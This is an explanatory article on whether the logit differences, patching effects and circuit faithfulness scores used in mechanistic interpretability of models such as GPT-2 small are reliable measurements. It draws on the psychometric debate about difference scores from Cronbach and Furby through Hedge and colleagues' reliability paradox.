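# Are logit-difference metrics in interpretability reliable measurements or noisy difference scores?

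## What is a logit difference, and where does interpretability research use it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by analyzing the computations inside it. Researchers studying a language model usually pick a narrow task, find the parts of the model that matter for it, and then try to work out what each part does. To find those parts, they generally start with the logit difference, which is how much higher the model rates the right answer than one particular wrong answer. They then score each part by how much this difference changes when they interfere with that part.

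Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether difference scores can be trusted, because subtracting one noisy measurement from another can remove what the two share and leave mostly noise. Whether that concern applies to language models depends on what researchers subtract from what. Most published results involve several nested subtractions.

### From a prompt to a logit

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to one.

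The usual example is a task called indirect object identification, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the sensible next word is "Mary" (the indirect object), not "John" (the subject). Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens and the model gave "Mary" a logit of 15, "John" 13 and "the" 12. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The logit difference between the two names is 15 − 13 = 2.

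Subtracting 115 from all three logits makes them −100, −102 and −103. This shrinks every exponential and their sum by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change, and neither does the difference of 2 between the first two logits. A single logit therefore has no meaningful zero point. This matters in practice because GPT-2's raw logit for the target token is around −100. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) points out that a method that divides this number among the model's parts ends up explaining an arbitrary offset.

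The same cancellation gives the logit difference a second meaning. The logarithm of a token's probability is

$$\log P(a) = \text{logit}(a) - \log \sum_{v} e^{\text{logit}(v)}$$

and the last term is identical for every token on a given prompt. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) works through the algebra: subtract one token's log-probability from another's and only the two logits remain. A logit difference is therefore a difference in log-probability, or the logarithm of the odds between two answers. A difference of 2 puts the odds at about 7.4 to 1 in favour of "Mary". A difference of 1 means about 2.7 to 1, which Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, set as their minimum for a gap worth explaining. Part of their reason was that running a model at lower numerical precision can shift logits by as much as 0.5.

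The logit difference leaves out all other tokens, including any that score higher than both names. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but its average probability was only 49%. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) had GPT-2 small generate its most likely continuation, and it scored 92% on their version of the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80% for the model.

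### Dividing the difference among components

Logit differences suit these models because their architecture, the transformer, builds its final vector by addition. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token. Every layer adds its output to this vector. Some layers consist of attention heads, which move information between positions; the others, called MLP layers, process each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that the heads within a layer work independently and that their outputs add up. The final vector at the last position is therefore a sum with one term per component.

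Each token in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the final residual stream. Write $u$ for the unembedding vectors and $f_c$ for what component $c$ adds at the last position. Then

$$\text{logit difference} = \sum_c f_c \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$$

and each term in the sum is one component's direct logit attribution. In the invented example the total of 2.0 might break down like this: head A contributes +2.0, head B +1.2, head C −0.9, a constant bias −1.0, and everything else together +0.7.

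Wang and colleagues found three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small that copy the indirect object's name to the output, and two heads that push the other way. Nanda reports in *Attribution Patching* that a constant bias in the model favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit because "John" is the more common token. The total logit difference in his example is only about 3, so about a third of the measured difference on a single prompt can come from the choice of names.

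Direct attribution takes little compute because it needs only one run of the model. It is slightly inexact because a normalisation step rescales the final vector before the dot product, and researchers usually treat that scale as fixed. A bigger limitation is that later layers can erase what an earlier layer wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a head in the first layer of a four-layer model that gets large attributions on hand-picked prompts. Feeding that head unrelated text barely changed its attribution, so the score hardly depended on the prompt.

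### Swapping activations between prompts

Activation patching tests a component by intervening on it. The researcher writes a counterfactual prompt, a minimally changed version that calls for a different answer. Here that could be "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is now "John". The model runs on both prompts while the researcher saves its activations, meaning the values its components compute. In a third run, on the original prompt, the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the counterfactual and lets the rest of the computation proceed. With invented logits for a patch of head A:

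| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 15.0 | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| Counterfactual prompt | 12.0 | 16.0 | −4.0 |
| Original prompt, head A replaced | 13.5 | 14.5 | −1.0 |

The patching effect is the logit difference after the patch minus the logit difference before it: −1.0 − 2.0 = −3.0. This is a difference of differences, computed from four logits.

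The table also shows why Nanda recommends running prompts in pairs, with each name as the right answer once. The right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's is 2 on the first prompt and 4 on the second. Averaging the two gives 3 and cancels the bias towards "John".

Direct attribution would have predicted a drop of 4 in the logit difference, because on the counterfactual prompt head A writes 2.0 in favour of "John" instead of 2.0 in favour of "Mary". The logit difference fell by only 3 because later heads compensated for the rest. Compensation in real models can be much larger than in this invented example. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads, which they called "backup name movers", started copying the name.

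What a patch can detect depends on the counterfactual. Both prompts above mention two people, a store and a drink, so any components that only predict that a name should come next are equally active in both, and patching them changes nothing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several alternatives for this sentence. Changing the second "John" to an unrelated name, for instance, reveals the components that detect a repeated name, while changing every name reveals all the components involved. Mueller and colleagues argue that the counterfactual largely defines the task.

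Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, starting from the counterfactual prompt and restoring one activation from the original. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) defines the effect this way and divides it by the gap in logit difference between the two prompts, so 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. If restoring head A raised the logit difference from −4.0 to −1.5, the effect would be 2.5 out of a gap of 6, or about 0.42.

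Corrupting inputs and restoring them can lead to different conclusions about which inputs matter. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that needs two inputs at once. Corrupting either input breaks the behaviour, so both look important, but restoring only one has no effect, so neither looks important. If either input is enough on its own, they look important only when restored.

### Scoring a whole circuit

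A circuit is a small set of model components, or of the edges connecting them, that researchers believe perform a task. To test a circuit, they run the model on the original prompt but replace the activations outside the circuit, typically with those from the counterfactual prompt. If the circuit does perform the task, the logit difference should stay close to the full model's, and faithfulness measures how close it stays.

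Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads and replaced everything else with average activations from prompts containing three unrelated names. The circuit's mean logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so they credited it with 87% of the model's performance. Later work usually measures from a floor. In the version Mueller and colleagues use,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

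where $m$ is the logit difference and the empty circuit is a model with every component replaced. If every replacement comes from the counterfactual prompt, the empty circuit in the running example scores −4.0. A circuit that reaches 1.1 then has a faithfulness of (1.1 + 4.0) / (2.0 + 4.0) = 0.85. One difference of logit differences sits on top of another, which is harmless enough while the bottom one is large.

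### Beyond two names

Researchers now use these scores well beyond toy sentences about shopping. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a circuit-finding competition that ranked its entries with measures built on this ratio. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) follows Zhang and Nanda's advice in using logit differences to locate attention heads in models that process images as well as text.

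Some tasks don't have exactly two one-word answers, so researchers adapt the metric. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgement in language models, pools the probabilities of four approving words ("Acceptable", "Yes" and their lower-case forms), does the same for four disapproving words, and takes the difference between the logarithms of the two pooled probabilities, so the softmax denominator still cancels.

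Logit differences are harder to define for answers longer than one token. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses only the first token of a multi-token country name. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), where the answers are numbers read off bar charts, instead sums log-probabilities over the whole answer. This distinguishes numbers that start with the same digit, but the earlier identity no longer holds, because once two answers diverge, the model is predicting from different text and the softmax denominators differ.

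Tan and colleagues applied the method to ordinary benchmark failures in Qwen3, a family of open models. They subtracted the logit of a correct token from that of the wrong token the model produced. A pair counted only if substituting the correct token led the model to a right answer and the logit difference exceeded 1. They found such a pair for only 17% of failures on GAIA2, a benchmark of long multi-step tasks, and 41% on the mathematics benchmark MATH. The filter is strict, but these figures give some idea of how often real behaviour offers a natural pair of tokens to compare, like "Mary" and "John".

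### From single prompts to a circuit

A single prompt is weak evidence about a task, so researchers average over many. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts in their indirect object experiments, and Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, generated 1,000. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats the mean over the dataset as an estimate of a component's expected effect over all the prompt pairs that could represent the task.

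Researchers then rank the components or edges by the size of their mean effect and keep those above a threshold, or the top $n$. Hanna and colleagues instead used a greedy search, which adds one edge at a time, because it gave more faithful circuits than taking the highest-ranked edges. They ranked edges by absolute score so that those with a strong negative effect stayed in. They were looking for circuits that contained 1–2% of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges and recovered at least 85% of the model's performance.

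Scoring that many edges exactly on 1,000 prompts would take about 65 million runs of the model, according to the formula Méloux and colleagues give. Most studies of edges therefore rely on gradient-based approximations.

How many edges to keep in a circuit is partly a matter of taste. Mueller and colleagues avoid choosing a single size by measuring faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They report the area under the resulting curve, which is larger when circuits perform well, and the area between the curve and 1, which increases with any departure from the full model.

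Averaging and cutting can together hide a good deal. Take three heads and four prompts, again with invented patching effects:

| Head | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.0 | −2.2 | −4.1 | −0.7 | −2.5 |
| D | 0.0 | −5.1 | +0.3 | −0.4 | −1.3 |
| E | −1.2 | −1.1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

A circuit of two heads would contain A and D. But E has nearly the same effect on every prompt, while D is included only because of its effect on the second prompt. Without that prompt, D's mean would fall to almost nothing and E would replace it, so the published diagram would show a different circuit even though the model had not changed.

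Every number in that table is exact in the sense that running the same model on the same prompts with the same patch gives the same logits, apart from rounding. But a second team repeating the study would probably write its own prompts, and might also choose a different counterfactual, a different cut-off or a copy of the model trained from a different random seed. Which of these numbers, from the single logit difference to the finished circuit, would then be the same?

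## Why were difference scores called unreliable, and what was the reply?

A student who sits two versions of the same exam in one week will usually get two different marks. Exam designers need to know how much of a mark would stay the same if the exam were repeated, and the same question applies to an attention head's score on a fresh set of prompts. Psychologists answer it with classical test theory, which goes back to Charles Spearman's work in the early 1900s. They argued about difference scores almost entirely within that theory, so its definitions matter.

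### True scores, errors and reliability

The theory treats an observed score $X$ as the sum of a true score $T$ and an error $E$. A person's true score is the average they would get over many independent repeats of the measurement. It is "true" only in the sense of being stable, and a badly designed exam has true scores too. Errors average out to zero and have no relation to true scores, so across a group of people the variances add:

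$$\text{var}(X) = \text{var}(T) + \text{var}(E), \qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{\text{var}(T)}{\text{var}(X)}$$

If the marks on an exam have a variance of 100 and true differences between students account for 80 of it, the exam's reliability is 80/100, or 0.8. Researchers can't observe true scores directly, but they can measure the correlation between two parallel versions of the exam, which equals the same ratio under the theory's assumptions.

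Reliability measures how well scores tell people apart, so it depends on who takes the exam as well as on the exam. Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Commentary on the Commentaries of Collins and Humphreys*, imagine six people who all have a true score of 100 and whose errors are around a ten-billionth of a point. Each score is almost exactly right, yet the reliability is zero, because all of the variation between the scores is error.

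### What subtraction does to reliability

Suppose a class takes a test before a course ($X$) and again afterwards ($Y$), and a researcher computes each student's gain score, $D = Y - X$. The two tests have standard deviations $s_X$ and $s_Y$ and reliabilities $r_X$ and $r_Y$, and the correlation between the observed scores is $c$.

The true scores on each test have a variance of $s^2 r$. The standard derivation also assumes that errors on the two occasions are unrelated, so the covariance between the tests, $c\,s_X s_Y$, must come entirely from true scores. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. Applying that rule to the true gains and then to the observed gains, and dividing one by the other, gives

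$$r_D = \frac{s_X^2\, r_X + s_Y^2\, r_Y - 2c\,s_X s_Y}{s_X^2 + s_Y^2 - 2c\,s_X s_Y}$$

Textbooks usually simplify this by giving both tests the same spread and the same reliability $r$. The standard deviations then cancel:

$$r_D = \frac{r - c}{1 - c}$$

With $r = 0.8$ and $c = 0.7$, the reliability of the gain is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. Suppose each test has a variance of 100, of which 80 is true and 20 is error, and the covariance between the tests is 70. Because the two tests rank the students in much the same way, subtracting one from the other removes most of the true variance, leaving 80 + 80 − 140 = 20, while the error variances add up to 40. Error therefore rises from a fifth of the variance in each test to two thirds of the variance in the gains.

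### The case against gain scores

In his 1950 textbook on mental tests, Harold Gulliksen was already pessimistic about the reliability of difference scores. The psychometrician Frederic Lord worked on how to estimate change properly in the 1950s and 1960s. In the best-known criticism, *How We Should Measure "Change"*, Cronbach and Furby (1970) extended the argument from gains over time to any difference between two variables.

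Their main complaint about raw gains was bias. Error in the pretest enters the gain with a minus sign, so a student who has a bad day at the pretest and an ordinary day at the posttest seems to have learned something, while a student with a lucky pretest seems to have learned little. Picking out "fast learners" by raw gain therefore favours people who happened to score low at the start.

Lord proposed estimating each person's true change by regression, using both scores. The posttest helps correct the pretest because, among students with the same pretest mark, those who do best later probably had a higher true score to begin with. In the symmetrical example above, Lord's method multiplies each gain's distance from the class average by the reliability of the gain. If the average gain is 5 and one student gained 15, the estimate is 5 + 0.33 × 10, or about 8.3. Cronbach and Furby improved the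 estimator by adding other information about each person, but advised most readers not to use it.

Their reason was that most research questions about change don't need a change score for each individual:

- To compare two treatments in a randomised experiment, they recommended comparing the posttest scores and adjusting for the pretest by analysis of covariance, which estimates from the data how far the pretest predicts the posttest. A gain score simply assumes that each extra point on the pretest is worth one point on the posttest.
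- To find out what kind of person learns fastest, they recommended regressing the posttest on true pretest scores and background variables.
- To pick out unusual individuals, they recommended comparing a person's estimated posttest score with the score that everything known beforehand would predict. This was the only purpose for which they kept any kind of gain score.
- To measure a psychological trait defined as a difference, they recommended finding the best weight for the second variable empirically, or keeping the two variables separate.

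Their example of a trait defined as a difference was interference on the Stroop test, in which people take longer to respond when a colour word such as "red" appears in ink of another colour. The usual interference score subtracts one reading speed from the other, and they saw little reason in advance to give the subtracted speed a weight of exactly one. They concluded that people asking about gains would usually be "better advised to frame their questions in other ways".

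Their objection, the harshest version of the case, was to individual gains, not to averages. They said that when one group takes a test before and after a treatment, the difference between the two means is the best available estimate of the average true change. Errors that average zero for each person also average out across people.

### Real differences in change

David Rogosa and John Willett replied in a short 1983 paper. Willett's Harvard page, *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change*, describes it as disputing the "standard myth" that difference scores are always unreliable. Their argument depends on whether people really differ in how much they change.

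The course notes *Critique of Difference Scores* set out the algebra. If nobody's true score changes, the true scores cancel and the gain is one error minus another, so its reliability is zero. Its reliability is also zero if everyone improves by the same amount. If people improve by different amounts, the gain contains those differences as well as the errors, and its reliability depends on how large the differences are relative to the errors.

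In the textbook example, two tests with reliabilities of 0.8 have a correlation of 0.7, which implies a correlation of 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88, between the true scores. The students' ranking hardly changed, so there was little variation in learning to measure. If true gains instead had a variance of 100 and were unrelated to where students started, the same errors would give the gain a reliability of 100/(100 + 40), or 0.71. The gain is calculated by the same subtraction in both classes, but it is more reliable in the second because the students' true gains vary more.

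In a 1989 paper, Willett showed that adding one or two more rounds of testing can greatly improve the reliability of measured change, because two rounds alone give a poor estimate of a person's rate of growth.

### Unequal spreads, shared errors and a misleading table

In the class where gains varied, the spread of scores changed too. The true variance rose from 80 to 180, so the observed variance rose from 100 to 200. Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, based much of their defence of gain scores on this kind of change. Most students know little about a subject before they study it, so their scores cluster near the bottom on the pretest and spread out on the later test. It is therefore unrealistic to assume equal spreads before and after a course, and when the two tests are equally reliable, that assumption makes the gain seem least reliable. Converting both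 sets of scores to standard units before subtracting forces the spreads to be equal and can needlessly lower the gain's reliability.

In one of their examples, the pretest has a reliability of 0.5, the posttest 0.9, and the true scores correlate at 0.5. If the pretest's standard deviation is a tenth of the posttest's, the gain has a reliability of 0.89. With equal standard deviations, the same formula gives 0.55. But in the first case the pretest has only a hundredth of the posttest's variance, so the gain is almost the same as the posttest score. Its high reliability therefore doesn't show that the subtraction has isolated change.

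Their argument about errors is stronger. The usual formula assumes that the errors on the two tests are unrelated, but a cold or a strict examiner may lower both of a student's scores. An error that affects both scores equally disappears when one is subtracted from the other. Cronbach and Furby had already recognized this, calling two scores "linked" when they come from one sitting or one observer and working out a separate reliability for that case.

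Suppose half the error variance in the original example, 10 out of 20, is common to both tests. The gain's error variance is then 20 + 20 − 20 = 20 instead of 40, and its reliability rises from 0.33 to 0.5. The shared error also raises the observed correlation from 0.7 to 0.8. A researcher who put that 0.8 into the textbook formula would get a reliability of (0.8 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0, when the actual reliability is 0.5.

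Linking two measurements can also increase the error in their difference. Cronbach and Furby mention reading speed and comprehension measured on the same passage. Someone who hurries scores higher on speed and lower on comprehension, so the two errors have opposite signs, and subtracting one score from the other adds their sizes together.

Williams and Zimmerman also objected to the tables that textbooks printed to show how bad gain scores are. These tables let the reliability of the tests vary while holding the observed correlation fixed. That combination makes little sense, because noisier tests also correlate less with each other. If the tests are equally reliable and their true scores correlate at $\rho$, the observed correlation is $c = r\rho$, and the formula becomes

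$$r_D = \frac{r(1-\rho)}{1 - r\rho}$$

With $\rho$ fixed at 0.2, raising the tests' reliability from 0.30 to 0.75 raises the gain's reliability from 0.25 to 0.70, so the gain is nearly as reliable as the tests.

The correction does less for gain scores when the true scores are highly correlated. In the running example, their correlation $\rho$ is 0.875. If the tests' reliability $r$ falls to 0.7, the textbook table gives the gain a reliability of zero, while the corrected formula gives 0.23. If $r$ rises to 0.9, the table gives 0.67 and the corrected formula only 0.53. So the old tables exaggerated both the damage from poor tests and the benefit of better ones. When true scores correlate at 0.9, even two tests with reliabilities of 0.9 produce a gain with a reliability of only 0.47.

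### How an unreliable score can give a powerful test

Overall and Woodward (1975), in *Unreliability of difference scores*, argued that the loss of reliability from subtracting is no reason to avoid difference scores in experiments that test whether a treatment works. A test based on differences can have its greatest statistical power (its chance of detecting a real effect) when the reliability of those differences is zero.

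Suppose 25 students gain 5 points on average. The usual test statistic, $t$, is the average gain divided by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the gains divided by the square root of 25. A larger $t$ is stronger evidence of a real gain.

| Class | True variance of gains | Error variance of gains | Reliability | $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains the same | 0 | 40 | 0 | 3.95 |
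| Gains vary a little | 20 | 40 | 0.33 | 3.23 |
| Gains vary a lot | 100 | 40 | 0.71 | 2.11 |
| Gains vary a little, noisier tests | 20 | 160 | 0.11 | 1.86 |

Across the first three classes, reliability rises while the evidence of a treatment effect gets weaker. A treatment that has the same effect on everyone is easy to detect but leaves no differences between people to measure. In the last class, noisy tests make the reliability low and also weaken the evidence.

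Zimmerman and Zumbo (2015), in *Resolving the Issue of How Reliability is Related to Statistical Power*, explain the pattern in general terms. Power depends on the sum of the true variance and the error variance, which a significance test doesn't separate, while reliability depends on their ratio. The ratio doesn't determine the sum, so power can be high or low at a given reliability.

Critics had objected to the paradox as soon as it appeared, and Overall and Woodward (1976), in *Reassertion of the paradoxical power of tests of significance*, replied that it didn't depend on reliability being exactly zero, which is just the end of a continuous relationship between reliability and power. Humphreys and Drasgow (1989), in *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power*, called the result "statistical legerdemain" and gave three reasons not to overstate its importance.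 The reliability of the two original tests does affect power, even if that of the difference doesn't. One can also define reliability so that power rises with it. Their most serious objection was that the statistical model behind the paradox rarely suits psychological data.

Overall (1989), in *Contradictions Can Never a Paradox Resolve*, agreed with the first point and said that he and Woodward had made it themselves. Noise in the tests weakens the correlation between pretest and posttest, and difference scores are useful only when that correlation is substantial. When the two tests have equal variance, the gain has a smaller variance than the posttest alone only if the correlation is above 0.5. He criticized the new definition, which counted the treatment effect as part of the true variance, because reliability would then depend on which treatments the experimenter chose to compare.

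He also disagreed with the advice to prefer analysis of covariance everywhere. He thought it was the better method in randomised experiments, but for groups that differed before treatment, he cited simulations in which it produced too many false positives while simple differences did not. Cronbach and Furby had been more pessimistic about such groups, holding that no adjustment could be trusted to make the comparison fair.

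The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. In their rejoinder, *Paradoxes, contradictions, and illusions* (1989), Humphreys and Drasgow accept that a test on difference scores can be powerful but insist that it needs reliable original measurements. Zimmerman, Williams and Zumbo (1993), in *Reliability of measurement and power of significance tests based on differences*, confirmed the paradox with power calculations and traced it to the same distinction between the sum of the two variances and their ratio. Humphreys (1993), in *Further Comments on Reliability and Power of Significance Tests*, objected that statisticians get such results by independently varying quantities that researchers can't vary independently in practice. That is a fair objection about how often the extreme case occurs, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

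### The reliability paradox

Most of this argument relied on formulas and hypothetical values. Williams and Zimmerman noted that few people had measured the reliability of real gains. Two decades later, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) collected the missing kind of data in *The reliability paradox*, with tasks that laboratories had used for years.

They tested undergraduates in three studies, with 50, 62 and 42 participants. Each person did the same tasks in two 90-minute sessions, normally three weeks apart. The studies used seven tasks, most of them scored by subtraction. In the flanker task, for instance, people press a key to show which way a central arrow points. The arrows around it point the same way (congruent trials) or the opposite way (incongruent trials), and the score is how much slower people respond on incongruent trials than on congruent ones. Everyone did 240 trials of each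 kind per session, plus 240 neutral ones.

The researchers measured reliability with an intraclass correlation, which divides the variance between people by the sum of that variance, the error variance and any overall shift between sessions. In the first study, reaction times had a reliability of 0.74 on congruent flanker trials and 0.66 on incongruent ones, but the difference between them had a reliability of 0.40. That estimate is rough because it comes from 47 people (95% interval 0.12 to 0.61), and the second study gave 0.57 for the same difference.

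The table gives some of their results. In the Navon task, people identify either a large letter or the small letters that make it up. In the digit task, they judge whether a number is above or below five. The digit task's score compares trials where the responding hand is on the same side as the number on an imagined left-to-right line with trials where it isn't.

| Difference score | Reliability, easier condition | Reliability, harder condition | Reliability, difference |
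|---|---|---|---|
| Flanker reaction time, first study | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Flanker reaction time, second study | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Stroop reaction time, first study | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Navon reaction time, small letters minus large | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Flanker errors, first study | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Flanker errors, second study | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Navon errors, small letters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
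| Digit task errors | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

The flanker reaction times illustrate the old formula. Subtraction reduced the noise, but it reduced the true differences between people proportionally more. The standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in one person's score, was 24 milliseconds on congruent trials, 32 on incongruent trials and 15 for the difference. If we ignore shifts between sessions, these figures imply that true scores had a standard deviation of about 40 milliseconds on congruent trials but only about 12 for the difference. People who respond quickly to one kind of arrow also respond quickly to the other, so subtraction removes that general speed, and people differ much less in what remains.

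By contrast, the second study's flanker error cost and the Navon error cost for small letters were more reliable than either of their parts, although one participant with an extreme score in both sessions contributed to the Navon result (without them, it falls to 0.74). Hedge and colleagues explain that people seldom make mistakes on congruent trials in these tasks. The baseline therefore hardly varies, and the difference mostly reflects errors on incongruent trials. These are real cases of the unequal spreads that Williams and Zimmerman described, and they have the same drawback that subtracting the baseline changes little. Nor are error costs reliable in general, since the digit task's reliability was 0.03.

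The Navon reaction times are the clearest example. People respond faster to the large letter than to the small ones, and this effect was robust and of similar size in every session, yet its reliability was zero. Experimenters call an effect "reliable" when it turns up in nearly everybody. They treat variance between people as noise, and it goes into the denominator of the $t$ statistic, but the same variance is the numerator of the intraclass correlation. When people differ little, the effect is therefore easier to detect but its intraclass correlation is lower, which is Overall and Woodward's paradox again. Experimenters have spent decades keeping the tasks that give almost everyone the same effect, and those are bad tasks for ranking people.

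Most of the key scores had similarly poor reliabilities when a single session was split into halves, so changes in people over the three weeks don't seem to explain the low values. A questionnaire about impulsive behaviour gave reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.91 in the same samples, so the students were not simply too alike to rank.

Noise in these scores lowers their expected correlation with other measures, such as brain measurements. Spearman's formula gives the expected correlation as the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two traits truly correlate at 0.5 and each measure has a reliability of 0.6, the expected correlation is 0.3, and a study needs 84 people to detect it, compared with 29 for a correlation of 0.5.

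Although raw reaction times are more reliable than difference scores, Hedge and colleagues did not conclude that researchers should stop using difference scores. Raw reaction times also correlate with general intelligence, so they may predict other scores for reasons unrelated to the conflict between arrows. Hedge and colleagues suggested that researchers look at other methods, including mixed-effects models, which estimate several sources of variation together, and that they report the reliability of whatever score they use.

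### Comparing groups

After that paper, many researchers assumed that low reliability was a problem for ranking individuals but not for comparing groups. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, quote several papers that make this assumption and argue that they confuse within-group effects with between-group effects. A within-group effect compares the same people under two conditions and is easier to detect when people are alike. A between-group effect compares different people, such as patients and healthy controls, and depends on differences between people that a robust task suppresses.

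Their derivation takes the gap between two group means and measures it in standard deviations. Random errors leave the gap itself unbiased on average, but they widen the spread within each group, so the standardised difference shrinks:

$$d_{\text{observed}} = d_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

At a reliability of 0.40, a true difference of 0.8 standard deviations between two groups shows up as 0.51. By their sample-size formula, detecting it with 80% power takes about 123 people in total instead of 49. If researchers form the groups by splitting people on a second noisy measure, such as a symptom scale, some people end up in the wrong group and the observed difference shrinks further.

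This seems to contradict Overall and Woodward, who were also writing about differences between groups. In both arguments, noisier measurements make those differences harder to detect. The arguments differ on what happens when people become more alike. Karvelis and Diaconescu assume that the gap between the groups grows and shrinks with the true spread between people. That is reasonable for patients and controls if, as in their simulations, the patients are the tail of one continuous distribution. It doesn't hold for a treatment that adds five points to everyone, because the gap stays at five points however alike the people are. As they become more alike, the reliability can fall to zero while the effect becomes easier to detect. You can't tell from the coefficient alone whether the errors are large or the differences between people are small, which is why Hedge and colleagues reported the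 standard error of measurement, in milliseconds or percentage points, beside every reliability.

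## Does the argument about difference scores apply to logit differences?

The psychometric case against difference scores assumes that repeating a measurement gives different readings. Rerunning a language model on the same input gives nearly the same logits, so if error meant only variation between repeats, the reliability $r$ of a run would be 1. The textbook formula would then give the difference between two runs a reliability of $(1 - c)/(1 - c) = 1$ for any correlation $c$ below 1 between the runs.

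The argument about difference scores applies to variation between sets of prompts, but it affects the two subtractions in a patching effect differently, and the answer depends on what the researcher wants to rank. The concepts below come from psychometrics, and applying them to patching is an inference. The numbers in the running example are invented.

### How well a run repeats

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why this doesn't make a model's calculations random. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives identical results. Running a whole model again also gives identical results, as long as the hardware, software and batch size (the number of prompts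 processed together) stay the same. Changing the batch size can change the order of the additions, and therefore the logits.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In one example, which used the 16-bit number format BF16, the candidates for the next word included "know" and "have". One run gave them probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91%, and another run on the same text gave 46.64% and 46.65%. Taking logarithms gives logit differences of 0.12 and almost exactly 0. Such discrepancies nearly vanished in the 32-bit format FP32, which took about twice as much memory and time.

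A shift of 0.12 is small compared with GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56 on indirect object identification, but it could exceed the effect of a minor edge. Large raw logits make the problem worse. GPT-2's raw logits are around −100, and BF16, which keeps seven bits for the fractional part of a number, can represent only multiples of 0.5 at magnitudes between 64 and 128. If a patch lowered one such logit by 0.01, the stored value would stay the same on about 98 prompts in 100 and jump by 0.5 on the other two. Researchers can mostly ignore this if they use FP32 and a fixed batch size, as the rest of the example assumes.

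The remaining variation comes from the researcher's own choices. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates why this matters, using simulated data in which three language models grade 120 written requests by learners of English. Each model grades every request five times under each of four wordings of the instructions. Repeated runs of one model with one wording had a median agreement of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But a single grade had a reliability of only 0.74 when other wordings and models counted as equally acceptable. Averaging five runs raised that only to 0.78, because repetition averages out only the variation between runs. That variation is close to zero in patching, so repeating a patching run adds almost nothing to reliability.

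### Subtracting one logit from another

The first subtraction in a patching effect takes one token's logit from another's within a single run. This differs from subtracting a pretest mark to get a gain score, because a single logit includes an arbitrary constant and so, unlike a pretest mark, can't be interpreted by itself.

The constant depends on details of training that have little to do with any task. In experiments for *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026), the average logit diverged at high learning rates in models trained without a correction. Some corrections held it near zero, while others held it at negative values. TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research, can also change the constant, because it centres a model's unembedding matrix by default when it loads the weights. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the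 Projection Kernel* (2026) shows that this centring doesn't affect the probabilities. Two researchers could therefore run the same GPT-2 on the same prompt and record different logits for "Mary" but the same logit difference.

An intervention can shift the constant too. If a patch raises the logit of "Mary" by 1 and every other logit by 2, the probability of "Mary" falls even though its logit rises. *Every Component Is a Lookup* gives this as a reason not to treat a change in a raw logit as a change in the model's behaviour.

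Cronbach and Furby had asked why anyone should subtract the second variable with a weight of exactly one. For logits, the softmax function fixes the weight at one, because its output doesn't change when the same constant is added to every logit. If a researcher subtracted $w$ times the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary", adding a constant $k$ to both logits would change the result by $(1 - w)k$, which is zero only when $w = 1$. The researcher therefore has no better weight to estimate from data.

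This subtraction also removes anything that raises both names' logits equally. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly because it controls for components that only make names in general more likely.

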